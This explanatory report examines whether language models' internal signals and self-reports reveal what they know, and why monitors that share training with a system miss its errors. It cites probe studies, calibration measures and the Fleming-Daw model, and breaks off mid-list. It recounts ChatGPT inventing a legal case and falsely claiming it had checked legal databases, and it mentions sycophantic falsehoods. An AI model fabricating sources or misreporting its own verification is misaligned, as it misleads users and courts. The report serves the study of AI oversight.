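# Can a system's internal signals be trusted to show what it knows, and can it detect its own collapse?

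## The question and the terms it needs

An *internal signal* is any quantity a machine-learning system computes or reports about itself that looks like evidence of how well it knows what it is answering. Examples are the probability it gives each word, the activity inside its layers and the confidence it states when a user asks. Developers use these signals to decide which answers to accept and which to check, and some training methods reward a model for them. It is an open question how closely the signals follow a system's *epistemic state*, which is what it does and doesn't have good grounds to answer correctly, whether or not it says so. A further question is whether a system can notice that it has gone wrong when the same training shaped both the fault and its ability to notice it.

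A 2023 court case illustrates most of the difficulty. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, researched a brief for an injury claim against the airline Avianca using ChatGPT, which supplied a nonexistent decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to The New Republic, Schwartz then typed "is Varghese a real case", and ChatGPT replied that it was and gave the full citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for earlier confusion and claimed to have double-checked the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

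The judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that ChatGPT had fabricated the decision. The clerk of the appeals court named on the opinion confirmed that the ruling was not authentic, and its docket number belongs to another case. Schwartz had looked up the citation himself, found nothing, and relied on it anyway. Similar mistakes have occurred with newer chatbots. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who asked Claude to correct the fabricated quotations in a draft and filed the result unread. A Louisiana judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

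Both lawyers asked the model that made the error to check for it. A lookup outside the model finally exposed the inventions. Could anything inside ChatGPT have exposed *Varghese* sooner?

### Four signals and who can read them

A language model runs only forward when it answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) lists the stages: the model encodes the input, passes it through a stack of layers, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and selects one. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

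That list does not include **gradients**. A gradient is how much, and in which direction, a loss or a prediction changes when the system's parameters, its stored numerical weights, change slightly. A loss is a number measuring how far an output is from a target. Computing a gradient normally takes a backward pass through the layers. Training runs one at every step to determine which way to shift the parameters. An engineer who has the weights can also run one on a finished model to examine it from outside, but the model that answered Schwartz had no gradient available to it.

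Even during training, gradients can look healthy while learning goes wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, argue that a learner relying only on momentary reward, loss and gradient size can settle stably on false beliefs, because consistently false feedback need not look noisy. They formally claim only that such cases exist and leave open how common they are.

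People also use "gradient" loosely for any internal tendency a system follows, such as a chatbot's tendency to say "yes" when that suits the conversation. In a running language model, that tendency consists of higher probabilities on some tokens than on others. In this report, "gradient" has only its mathematical meaning, and "pull" refers to this kind of tendency.

**Output probabilities** come from the last step of the forward run. As the post *interpreting GPT* explains, they derive from a linear function of the final layer's activations. That function gives each token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a normalizing step turns the scores into probabilities:

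*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A common summary of the token probabilities *p*ᵢ is their entropy, *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Whoever runs the model can read these numbers, and some programming interfaces export them to outside users. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) notes that Apple's interface for its on-device model does not. A user without access can still ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The model itself gets back only the chosen token as input, not the token's probability.

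These are probabilities of text, and they can differ from the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability among several wordings of one correct answer, or put nearly all of it on a falsehood. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found models answering wrongly with high certainty even where they held the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) reports that 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The most awkward result for the *Varghese* case comes from Mason and Anand. Entropy helped to separate sound answers from fabrications across their questions as a whole, but for citations the relationship was reversed, because the models produced invented citations with more confidence than real ones. They tested four families of open models and not ChatGPT, so this is only a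 hint about what Schwartz would have seen, but it suggests that access to the probabilities might not have helped him.

**Hidden states** are the vectors that pass from layer to layer before the model outputs a word. Researchers who have the weights can record, compare and alter them. For example, the "logit lens" of *interpreting GPT* applies the final layer's scoring function to earlier layers to show which tokens scored highest partway through. The model also has a kind of access to its hidden states, since later layers and later words draw on earlier ones. When Schwartz asked his second question, the computation behind the reply could draw on states from the first answer. But a system can use a state without representing that it has one, as a thermostat does with its temperature reading. *Second-order computation* goes further, because it represents the system's own states as its subject.

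**Verbal self-reports** are what the system writes about itself, and anyone can read them. Researchers collect them with fixed prompts. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and lists ten grades of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". But the grade is itself generated text. A quiz item in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, uses the sentence "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", where the same process predicts both the "99%" and the wrong city.

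A self-report can still be evidence if it depends on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this condition grounding, meaning that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model's description of itself as a transformer (the standard design of language models) is accurate but ungrounded if the model gives it only because training taught it the phrase.

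There are reasons to doubt that an answer to "are you sure?" usually meets the condition. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as text from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. But models can also abandon correct answers when challenged. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a UNESCO and University College London study in which 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. In his own smaller test of three chatbots, only one gave in.

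The signals can disagree about a single answer. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 kept giving the same correct answer to a question about sneezing, so repeated sampling indicated high confidence. But the hedged wording of its reply made its verbal confidence score much lower.

### Monitors and measures

A *monitor* is the part or process that checks whether a system's answers or states are sound. Schwartz's second question turned ChatGPT into a monitor of its own first answer. Zhang and colleagues use the word for an internal sensor that tracks how a learner's beliefs and uncertainty shift over recent experience.

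A monitor and the system it checks have *shared optimisation* when the same training objective, data or parameters shape both. ChatGPT checking ChatGPT is a clear example. The sharing can also be partial, since another company's model has different parameters but may have learned from much of the same text. The appeals court's clerk shared none of these with the chatbot. The clerk's search of the court's records was an *outside check*, a test of correctness whose result does not depend on the system's own beliefs.

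*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about seventy. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts *N* answers into bins *B*ₘ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

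ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

On factual questions, Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's on-device model had an average stated confidence of 98.8% and a calibration error of 70 points, which implies that about 29% of its answers were right.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a signal scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that states 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

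Stated confidence ranks answers poorly in both sets of experiments. Pandey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.47 for Apple's model, which is no better than guessing. Mason and Anand report 0.28 to 0.36, so stated confidence tended to be higher for their models' wrong answers than for their right ones. Mason and Anand's questions included plausible fictions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, which may partly explain the difference. Other signals ranked answers better. Token entropy reached 0.757 in Mason and Anand's data, and agreement across five samples reached 0.749 on trivia questions put to Apple's model.

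*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge, and more data could remove it, as a search of court records removes any doubt about *Varghese*. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity or noise in the matter itself, such as the next toss of a fair coin, and remains however much data is collected. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may divide its probability between Tbilisi and Atlanta while knowing both capitals, because "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. Both kinds of uncertainty raise entropy, so high entropy alone does not show that the model lacks knowledge.

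### Three kinds of collapse

*Collapse* is a loss of accuracy or variety that the system's own confidence does not show. The word covers three different processes.

**Answer collapse** is the narrowing of a model's answers under training, as when a model that once spread its probability over four plausible replies now gives one of them nearly every time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite one form, "preference collapse", as a proposed explanation of overconfidence, in which a model trained to please human raters stops giving weight to alternatives that may be correct and concentrates its probability on the remaining answers. In their comparison, chat models had accuracy a few points higher than base models and calibration error about 16 points higher. An observer can look for narrowing by sampling many answers and comparing them with those of an earlier version.

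**Representational collapse** occurs when distinct inputs merge in the hidden states. Suppose two drugs with similar names end up at the same vector. Any later step that uses only that vector, including one that computes confidence, must treat the drugs identically, so a monitor at that stage cannot detect the merger. Someone who knows that the drugs differ can find the fault by comparing their hidden states.

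**Model collapse** is the degradation that results from training models on their own outputs. A model's generated text underrepresents rare facts and unusual phrasings, so a successor trained on that text gets fewer examples of them, and the loss can compound over generations. The later model may be quite confident about the narrower data it learned from. Detecting the loss requires comparing the later model with the original data or an earlier model.

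### Three positions

The first position, *trust the signals*, holds that when a model learns to predict well, its probabilities and hidden states come to carry evidence of what it knows and doesn't know. The model, or an instrument attached to it, can use this evidence to catch errors before anyone looks up the answer.

The second is to *distrust them, because the monitor shares the system's faults*. Training that causes the system to make an error is likely to make the monitor rate that error as correct. High confidence then shows that the system and the monitor agree, but they would also agree if both were wrong.

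The third is to *trust them only as calibrated from outside*. How far to trust an internal signal depends on how well it has matched outside checks on similar questions. Once it has that record, it can stand in for checks nobody has time to make, until the system or the questions change.

They part on these points:

- Whether internal signals follow correctness itself or something that usually goes with it, such as familiar phrasing. Confidently invented citations are a case where the two separate.
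- How far a fault in training spreads. It might corrupt the answers and leave the hidden states informative, or it might reach everything a monitor could read.
- Whether a system has *privileged access*, that is, information about its own state that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs lacks.
- Whether a reasoner can vouch for its own reliability without assuming what it sets out to show.
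- What happens to a useful signal once training starts to reward it.
- How well a calibration made on one set of questions holds for the next, and how many outside checks it takes to find out.

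## The case for trusting internal signals

The first position rests on the fact that each token a language model selects carries only a small part of the information in the hidden state behind it. Suppose a model gives 1912 as the year of a shipwreck. That answer could come from a fact that appeared thousands of times in training, or from a guess in which 1912 was only slightly more probable than 1913. The text is the same in both cases, but the hidden states probably differ, because they are part of the process that produced the answer. Reading them may therefore provide evidence about the answer that the text doesn't contain.

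This argument shows that the hidden states could contain evidence, but not that anyone can extract it. Access to the hidden states is also an advantage only over readers who have just the text. The text and the weights together determine the hidden states (apart from small numerical differences), so anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them by running the question and answer through it. *HSRM* (2026), which attaches a 2-million-parameter reader to a frozen model (one whose weights no longer change), claims only that hidden states may contain information that a text-only checker has to infer indirectly.

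The usual instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state **h** and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The simplest kind is linear:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Training sets **w** and *b* using answers marked right or wrong, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model writes it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe read one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt, for each of 444 programming tasks. Its predictions of whether the model's first program would pass the tests had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length alone.

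It is less clear that hidden states are a better signal than output probabilities, which take less computation to read. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that token probabilities barely separated hallucinated from sound responses (AUROC 0.54 and 0.51 on two benchmarks), while two methods that read internal states averaged about 0.88 on another benchmark across twelve models. But five other internal methods did about as well as guessing. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with output confidence detecting hallucinations better than probes in all six of its models above 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157. The probes' advantage was timing, since in models above roughly a billion parameters their signal was strongest before the model generated its first word. The two papers used different models, data and probes, so both results may hold for their own cases, but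 together they rule out any general claim that hidden states are the better signal.

### Asking a model what it knows

The best-known early evidence for this position comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured two probabilities in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, without using a probe on a frozen model.

The first measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. After the model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to (A). P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general,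 and this gap grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers.

The second was P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before it proposes anything. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. The AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter version shows how far the result carried over to other tasks:

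| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, word completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Final word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking carried over only in part to new tasks, and calibration did so badly, with the trivia-trained version mostly underconfident. P(IK) did change sensibly with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

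The label "I know" may overstate what P(IK) measures, because a model could score well by estimating how hard a question is for anybody. In an early test of whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B showed a similar gap in favour of the questions that only B got right. P(IK) therefore contained a small amount of information specific to each model.

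The original P(True) result is a weak guide to what happens when a user asks a chatbot whether it is sure. Kadavath and colleagues studied mainly *pretrained* models, which have learned only to continue text. When they tested a model with further training on human ratings, its calibration was poor, though they could largely repair it by dividing the token scores by 2.5 before normalizing them. Their models also had no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's, whereas chat formats mark whose turn it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found that chat models are much more confident in their own answers than in those attributed to someone else.

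Predicting from internal signals whether an answer is correct also takes less compute than it used to, though it hasn't become much more accurate on trivia. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compares its AUROC of 0.879, from a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model, with the 0.864 reported in 2022, but cautions that such comparisons are loose. On average across the paper's models and datasets, an ordinary linear probe on hidden states did equally well.

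Long reasoning can make a model's success harder to predict from its internal activity before generation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested such predictions on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at high reasoning effort, where a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. A probe applied before the reasoning starts cannot use anything that happens during it, which is one reason to monitor the model throughout its answer.

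### Gnosis

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces a reader of this kind called Gnosis, which adds about 5 million parameters to a frozen model.

1. The model answers as usual. Gnosis records the final layer's hidden state at every token, and the *attention maps*, which are tables of how strongly each token draws on the others. A model has many of these, because each layer contains several attention heads.
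2. Gnosis shrinks both records to a fixed size, for example 192 positions for the hidden states and a 256-by-256 grid for each map. The cost of the later steps then doesn't grow with the length of the answer.
3. One small network looks for patterns along the sequence of hidden states and compresses them into a single vector.
4. Another summarizes each attention map, using learned features and simple statistics such as how spread out the attention is. It then combines the summaries across layers and heads into a second vector.
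5. A final network joins the two vectors and outputs *p̂*, the estimated probability that the answer is correct.

The labels came from answer keys. Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer about 14,000 competition maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, compared the answers with the known solutions, and marked each *y* = 1 for right or *y* = 0 for wrong. Training then minimized the average of

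−[*y* log *p̂* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p̂*)]

which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Their abstract describes the correctness cues as extractable "without external supervision". No human annotated the answers and no judge model is needed at run time, but an outside check supplied every training label.

They tested Gnosis on maths competitions, on 18,000 trivia questions that it hadn't seen, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions in 14 fields that it hadn't trained on. The comparisons included token entropy, two *reward models* (models trained to score other models' answers) with 8 billion parameters each, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. On trivia, the AUROC figures were:

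| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Qwen3 4B Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Skywork reward model (Qwen3 8B) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On maths, Gnosis scored 0.93 to 0.96 for the Qwen models and 0.85 for gpt-oss-20B, where Gemini scored 0.92. Gemini also did better on trivia answers from the smallest Qwen model. On MMLU-Pro, Gnosis scored lower, between 0.74 and 0.82, and Gemini was again slightly ahead for gpt-oss-20B.

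These are strong results for such a small reader, especially since Gnosis has no store of facts to check an answer against. The comparison somewhat favours Gnosis, because it was trained on maths and trivia answers from the same model it was judging, while the judges were general-purpose. Ghasemabadi and Niu also left out questions on which a model gave no valid answer. For Qwen3 8B that was 36% of the maths problems, so the scores don't measure how well Gnosis would handle those attempts.

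Gnosis can also score an unfinished answer, although it was trained only on complete ones. Given 40% of a maths solution, it performed as well as the reward model and a single-token probe did with the whole solution. A developer could use this to stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a larger model.

For the smallest Qwen model, hidden states alone scored 0.87 on trivia, the same as the full system, while attention alone scored 0.78. On maths, each scored 0.92 alone, and the two together scored 0.95. This fits the causal argument fairly well, because errors in a long calculation may come from how later steps use earlier ones, while a trivia answer depends more on whether the model has the fact.

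### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Gnosis shows that an added instrument can read correctness from a model's internal activity, but not that the model itself uses the same evidence. The best example of a model using such evidence is a circuit that Anthropic researchers traced in 2025 in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They broke the model's activity into *features*, each of which tends to be active for one recognizable kind of content, and mapped which features strengthen or weaken others.

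In this circuit, refusal is the default. Any prompt formatted as a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. Names also activate "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen the refusal. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups and allow the model to answer. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it had no record of him, but when they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball.

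The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, occasionally chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found directions in hidden states that could similarly make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes of unknown ones. These directions were found in a model without chat training but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently reused an existing distinction.

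The circuit can also misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous. Several "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the refusal, and the rest of the model produced a plausible title from the right field. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model refused.

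This explains how a model can confidently invent something without any part of it registering that the invention is false. The circuit responded to the familiar name even though the paper was not available. Something similar may have produced the invented citations that Mason and Anand found had higher confidence than real ones, but they did not trace the circuits in their models.

The account is also incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse in the Jordan example, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The Karpathy answer is a single example of a naturally occurring error, from one model.

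### Familiarity or knowledge?

The Karpathy case gives critics their main objection, that these signals track familiarity and only appear to track knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measures this problem in a family of Polish language models. One signal, the dispersion of a model's activations, separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.971 to 1.000. Yet on questions about the famous athletes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 0 of 42 right under the strict marking rule, and the 11-billion-parameter model got 19. A user who took the signal as evidence of knowledge would therefore have trusted the smaller model's answers about famous athletes, even though none were correct under that rule.

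Defenders of internal signals can accept this and reply that familiarity is only one of the signals available. Researchers train correctness readers on right and wrong answers, so training favours using anything else in the hidden states that predicts success. Gnosis works on competition maths, where familiarity with famous names doesn't help.

That reply doesn't rule out difficulty, since a reader of the signals might only be detecting hard problems. Comparing two answers to the same question rules out both explanations, because the names and the difficulty are the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. It first tested across different questions, 48 tokens into the reasoning and before any answer. Simple surface features of the text performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.515, and adding hidden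 states raised the AUROC by 0.243. A classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. On a second set of questions, built to test for difficulty, a baseline that included features of the question did about as well as the hidden states, but a signal still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

So part of the apparent self-knowledge in these experiments is probably an estimate of difficulty that a reader could also make from the question. The rest concerns the particular attempt, as the causal argument predicts, but it is smaller than the headline AUROC figures suggest.

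Models may make little use of the correctness information in their hidden states. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) removed the part of the hidden states that carried correctness information shared across models, and only 1.5% of predictions changed. In *Detection Without Correction*, pushing the hidden states along the direction found by the probe corrected none of the hallucinations in seven models. Familiarity, by contrast, clearly affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. If this holds more widely, models rely on familiarity even though a probe could read better evidence from their hidden states. Developers who can attach a probe would still benefit, but users who ask the model whether it is sure would gain little.

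### New tasks and new models

A probe that reads a model's internal signals is most useful where nobody has the answers yet, so it has to work on questions unlike those it trained on. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two without adjustment. It compared each probe with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For a Llama model, the probes beat the baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the datasets they trained on and 15.2 on the others, keeping about 81% of their margin. Gemma's probes had a larger margin than Qwen's on their own datasets but on average did worse than the baseline on the others. Qwen's were weak in both settings.

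How well a probe transfers between tasks can even depend on the direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on an internal signal related to how a model verifies its answers. A probe trained on judgments about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generalized across five types of truth, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a false statement was the expected one. This suggests the probes had partly learned what a listener expects to hear. Kadavath and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their own analysis did not distinguish the truth from what people say.

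Moving a reader to another model is harder still. Ghasemabadi and Niu had some success within one model family. A Gnosis reader trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on maths answers from the 4B Thinking model, against 0.96 for that model's own reader. They say Gnosis doesn't work as a universal judge for unrelated designs, or between models with very different styles of answer. *CHORD* (2026) ran a small test of three standard detectors on Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of about the same size. Each detector worked well on the model it was trained on and scored close to chance on the others. *Convergence Without Understanding* found a correctness signal shared across models, but its probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always choosing the more common label.

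A detector works better if it stays attached to one model and that model processes other models' answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that detectors of this kind could assess answers from a different model family, though each generally did best on answers from its own model. The size of the detector's model also mattered a good deal. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detected hallucinations from the hidden states of an observer model that hadn't written the text. This approach is practical because it works for models whose weights are secret. The results also weaken the causal argument a little, because some of the evidence must be in the text itself, where any sufficiently capable model could pick it up.

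To read a new model's internal states, a developer will usually need to train a new reader. Ghasemabadi and Niu put the computing cost at about $25 for gpt-oss-20B. The developer also needs thousands of questions with known answers, preferably similar to those users will ask.

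## The case that a monitor shares the faults of the system

A monitor can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error. Two clerks who add up an invoice separately will usually catch each other's slips, but if the invoice contains a misprint, both will reach the same wrong total and the check will pass. The second position holds that shared optimisation makes errors like the misprint common. If a language model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe for children, that belief affects its answer, and probably also its verdict when someone asks it to check the answer.

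A monitor can be useful without being wholly independent of the system. Its usefulness depends on how much of its error it shares with the system, and a model from psychology shows how quickly a check weakens as that share grows.

### Two samples of the same evidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out to explain how people judge their own decisions, for example about whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Let *d* be the true state, +1 for right and −1 for left. The person has two internal samples of it, each with some noise:

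*A* = *d* + *e*₁, which drives the choice

*C* = *d* + *e*₂, which drives the confidence

The noise terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ follow bell curves and have a correlation ρ. The person chooses right if *A* is above 0 and left otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the choice matches *d*, given *C* and the choice itself. By Bayes' rule, with left and right equally likely at the start,

P(*d* | *C*, choice) ∝ P(*C* | *d*) · P(choice | *C*, *d*)

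The monitoring part has no direct access to *A*. It performs a second-order computation, in which it infers what *A* probably was from *C* and the choice, much as it would when judging someone else's decision.

Suppose both noise terms are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the true state is +1. The person wrongly chooses left when *A* falls below 0, which happens 15.9% of the time. The monitor uses the left choice as evidence, which favours a leftward state by 84.1 to 15.9, or about 5.3 to 1. Its own sample, *C*, favours a rightward state by exp(2*C*) to 1. It therefore rates the choice as more likely wrong than right when exp(2*C*) exceeds 5.3, or when *C* is above 0.83. *C* averages 1 in this state, so it passes that threshold after 57% of errors. When the state is leftward, *C* averages −1 and passes the threshold after only 3.3% of correct choices.

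The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its figures are arithmetic from Fleming and Daw's equations and don't appear in their paper.

| Correlation of the noise | Errors the monitor flags | Correct choices it flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 3.3% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3.2% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 1.8% | 57% |
| 1 (identical samples) | none | none | – |

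In the last row, the monitor uses the same number that produced the choice. If that number pointed to left, the person chose left, so confidence in the choice can never fall below 50%.

The monitor's own sample is equally good in every row, so the monitor would be right 84% of the time in each if it made the choice itself. A developer who tested monitors only for accuracy would see no difference between one that catches more than half of the errors and one that catches none.

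The table also assumes that the monitor's threshold is set using the true correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 but the threshold is set as if the monitor were independent, the threshold would stay at 0.83 and the monitor would catch only about 1% of errors (again by arithmetic). In Fleming and Daw's simulations, mistaken beliefs about the noise produced various patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence, even though the samples had not changed.

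Sharing evidence with the system is harmless in itself. A monitor fails when it has no information to add, and correlation is an imperfect measure of that. Suppose the monitor keeps the original sample *A* and adds a second, independent one of the same quality. It then flags 67% of errors, with false alarms on 3.2% of correct choices, which is better than the fully independent monitor in the first row. Even perfectly correlated noise does little harm if the monitor's noise is half the size of the system's. A monitor given both exact noise levels could then flag 99% of errors with no false alarms, because most errors would produce a combination of choice and sample that no correct choice could.

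People seem to judge their decisions using more than the information that produced them. Fleming and Daw point out that people often notice a wrong button press immediately, without feedback, and that patients with damage to the front of the brain can become less accurate at judging their own decisions while still deciding as well as before. The model also predicts that people judge their decisions better when they can use their own action as evidence. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports this effect in two experiments, but only one showed the fall in overall confidence that the model also predicts.

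In a language model, the shared noise is anything that leads the model both to give a false answer and to judge that answer true, such as a false belief from training or a misleading detail in the prompt. Randomness in token selection is closer to independent noise. Schwartz's second question had a reasonable chance of exposing *Varghese* if ChatGPT had invented the case through one unlucky selection, but much less chance if its parameters made invented rulings look like real ones.

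### What a representation discards

A monitor can also fail because the information it needs is missing. Let *X* be an input, *H* the hidden state that a model computes from it, and *M* the output of a monitor that reads only *H*. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(*X*; *M*) ≤ I(*X*; *H*)

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. However clever the monitor is, its output cannot contain more information about the input than *H* does. Representational collapse, as with the two similarly named drugs, is the extreme case, in which *H* is the same for both inputs.

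The theorem limits only monitors that depend on *H* alone. A monitor that also reads the original question, or an earlier layer in which the drugs still differ, can do better. The theorem also does not imply that much information is missing in practice. A model may lose the difference between two rare drugs but still retain a signal that the name was unfamiliar, which is enough for a warning.

Research on image classifiers has shown that training can encourage this loss. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process makes the prediction from them. The Gaussian process has a built-in monitor, since its confidence falls as features get farther from those of the training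 images.

That monitor works only if unfamiliar images get unfamiliar features. Once such a system fits its training data, the main way left to improve its score is to reduce a complexity penalty,

log |*K* + σ²*I*|

where *K* records how similar the features of each pair of training images are, σ² is the assumed noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty shrinks as features crowd together or line up, so training rewards the network for merging them. In a small demonstration with two clusters of points on a plane, the network squashed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an empty region landed among the members of one cluster. The Gaussian process would be confident about that point because, in the features, it looks like training data.

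To measure the damage, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained systems on photographs from ten everyday categories and tested whether their uncertainty could separate such photographs from pictures of house numbers. AUROC here is the chance of ranking a familiar and an unfamiliar image correctly. One system classified 93.6% of the familiar photographs correctly, yet its AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing. A second, with almost the same accuracy, reached 0.876, so the collapse was not always complete. The remedy was to constrain the network *f* so that it roughly preserved distances between inputs:

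*L*₁ ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂ ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left-hand inequality prevents different inputs from merging. With the constraint, the two systems reached 0.959 and 0.958. They also used a different network design, so the constraint may not be the only reason for these results.

This is good evidence for the second position in one respect, because the same objective that trained the classifier also damaged its monitor. Accuracy on familiar images did not reveal the damage. Repair also required changing the system, because the existing features lacked the information that a better monitor would have needed. But these were image classifiers with an unusual training objective, and the result doesn't show how often language models merge things that users need kept apart.

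### A model judging its own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to review their own work, for instance to approve a change to a program before it takes effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested what happens to such reviews when the work stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes. They used ten models and three arrangements:

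- In a *fresh context*, the model saw the work for the first time in a message from the user.
- In the *same turn*, the model produced the work and rated it within a single reply.
- In the *previous turn* arrangement, the work stood in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asked for a rating.

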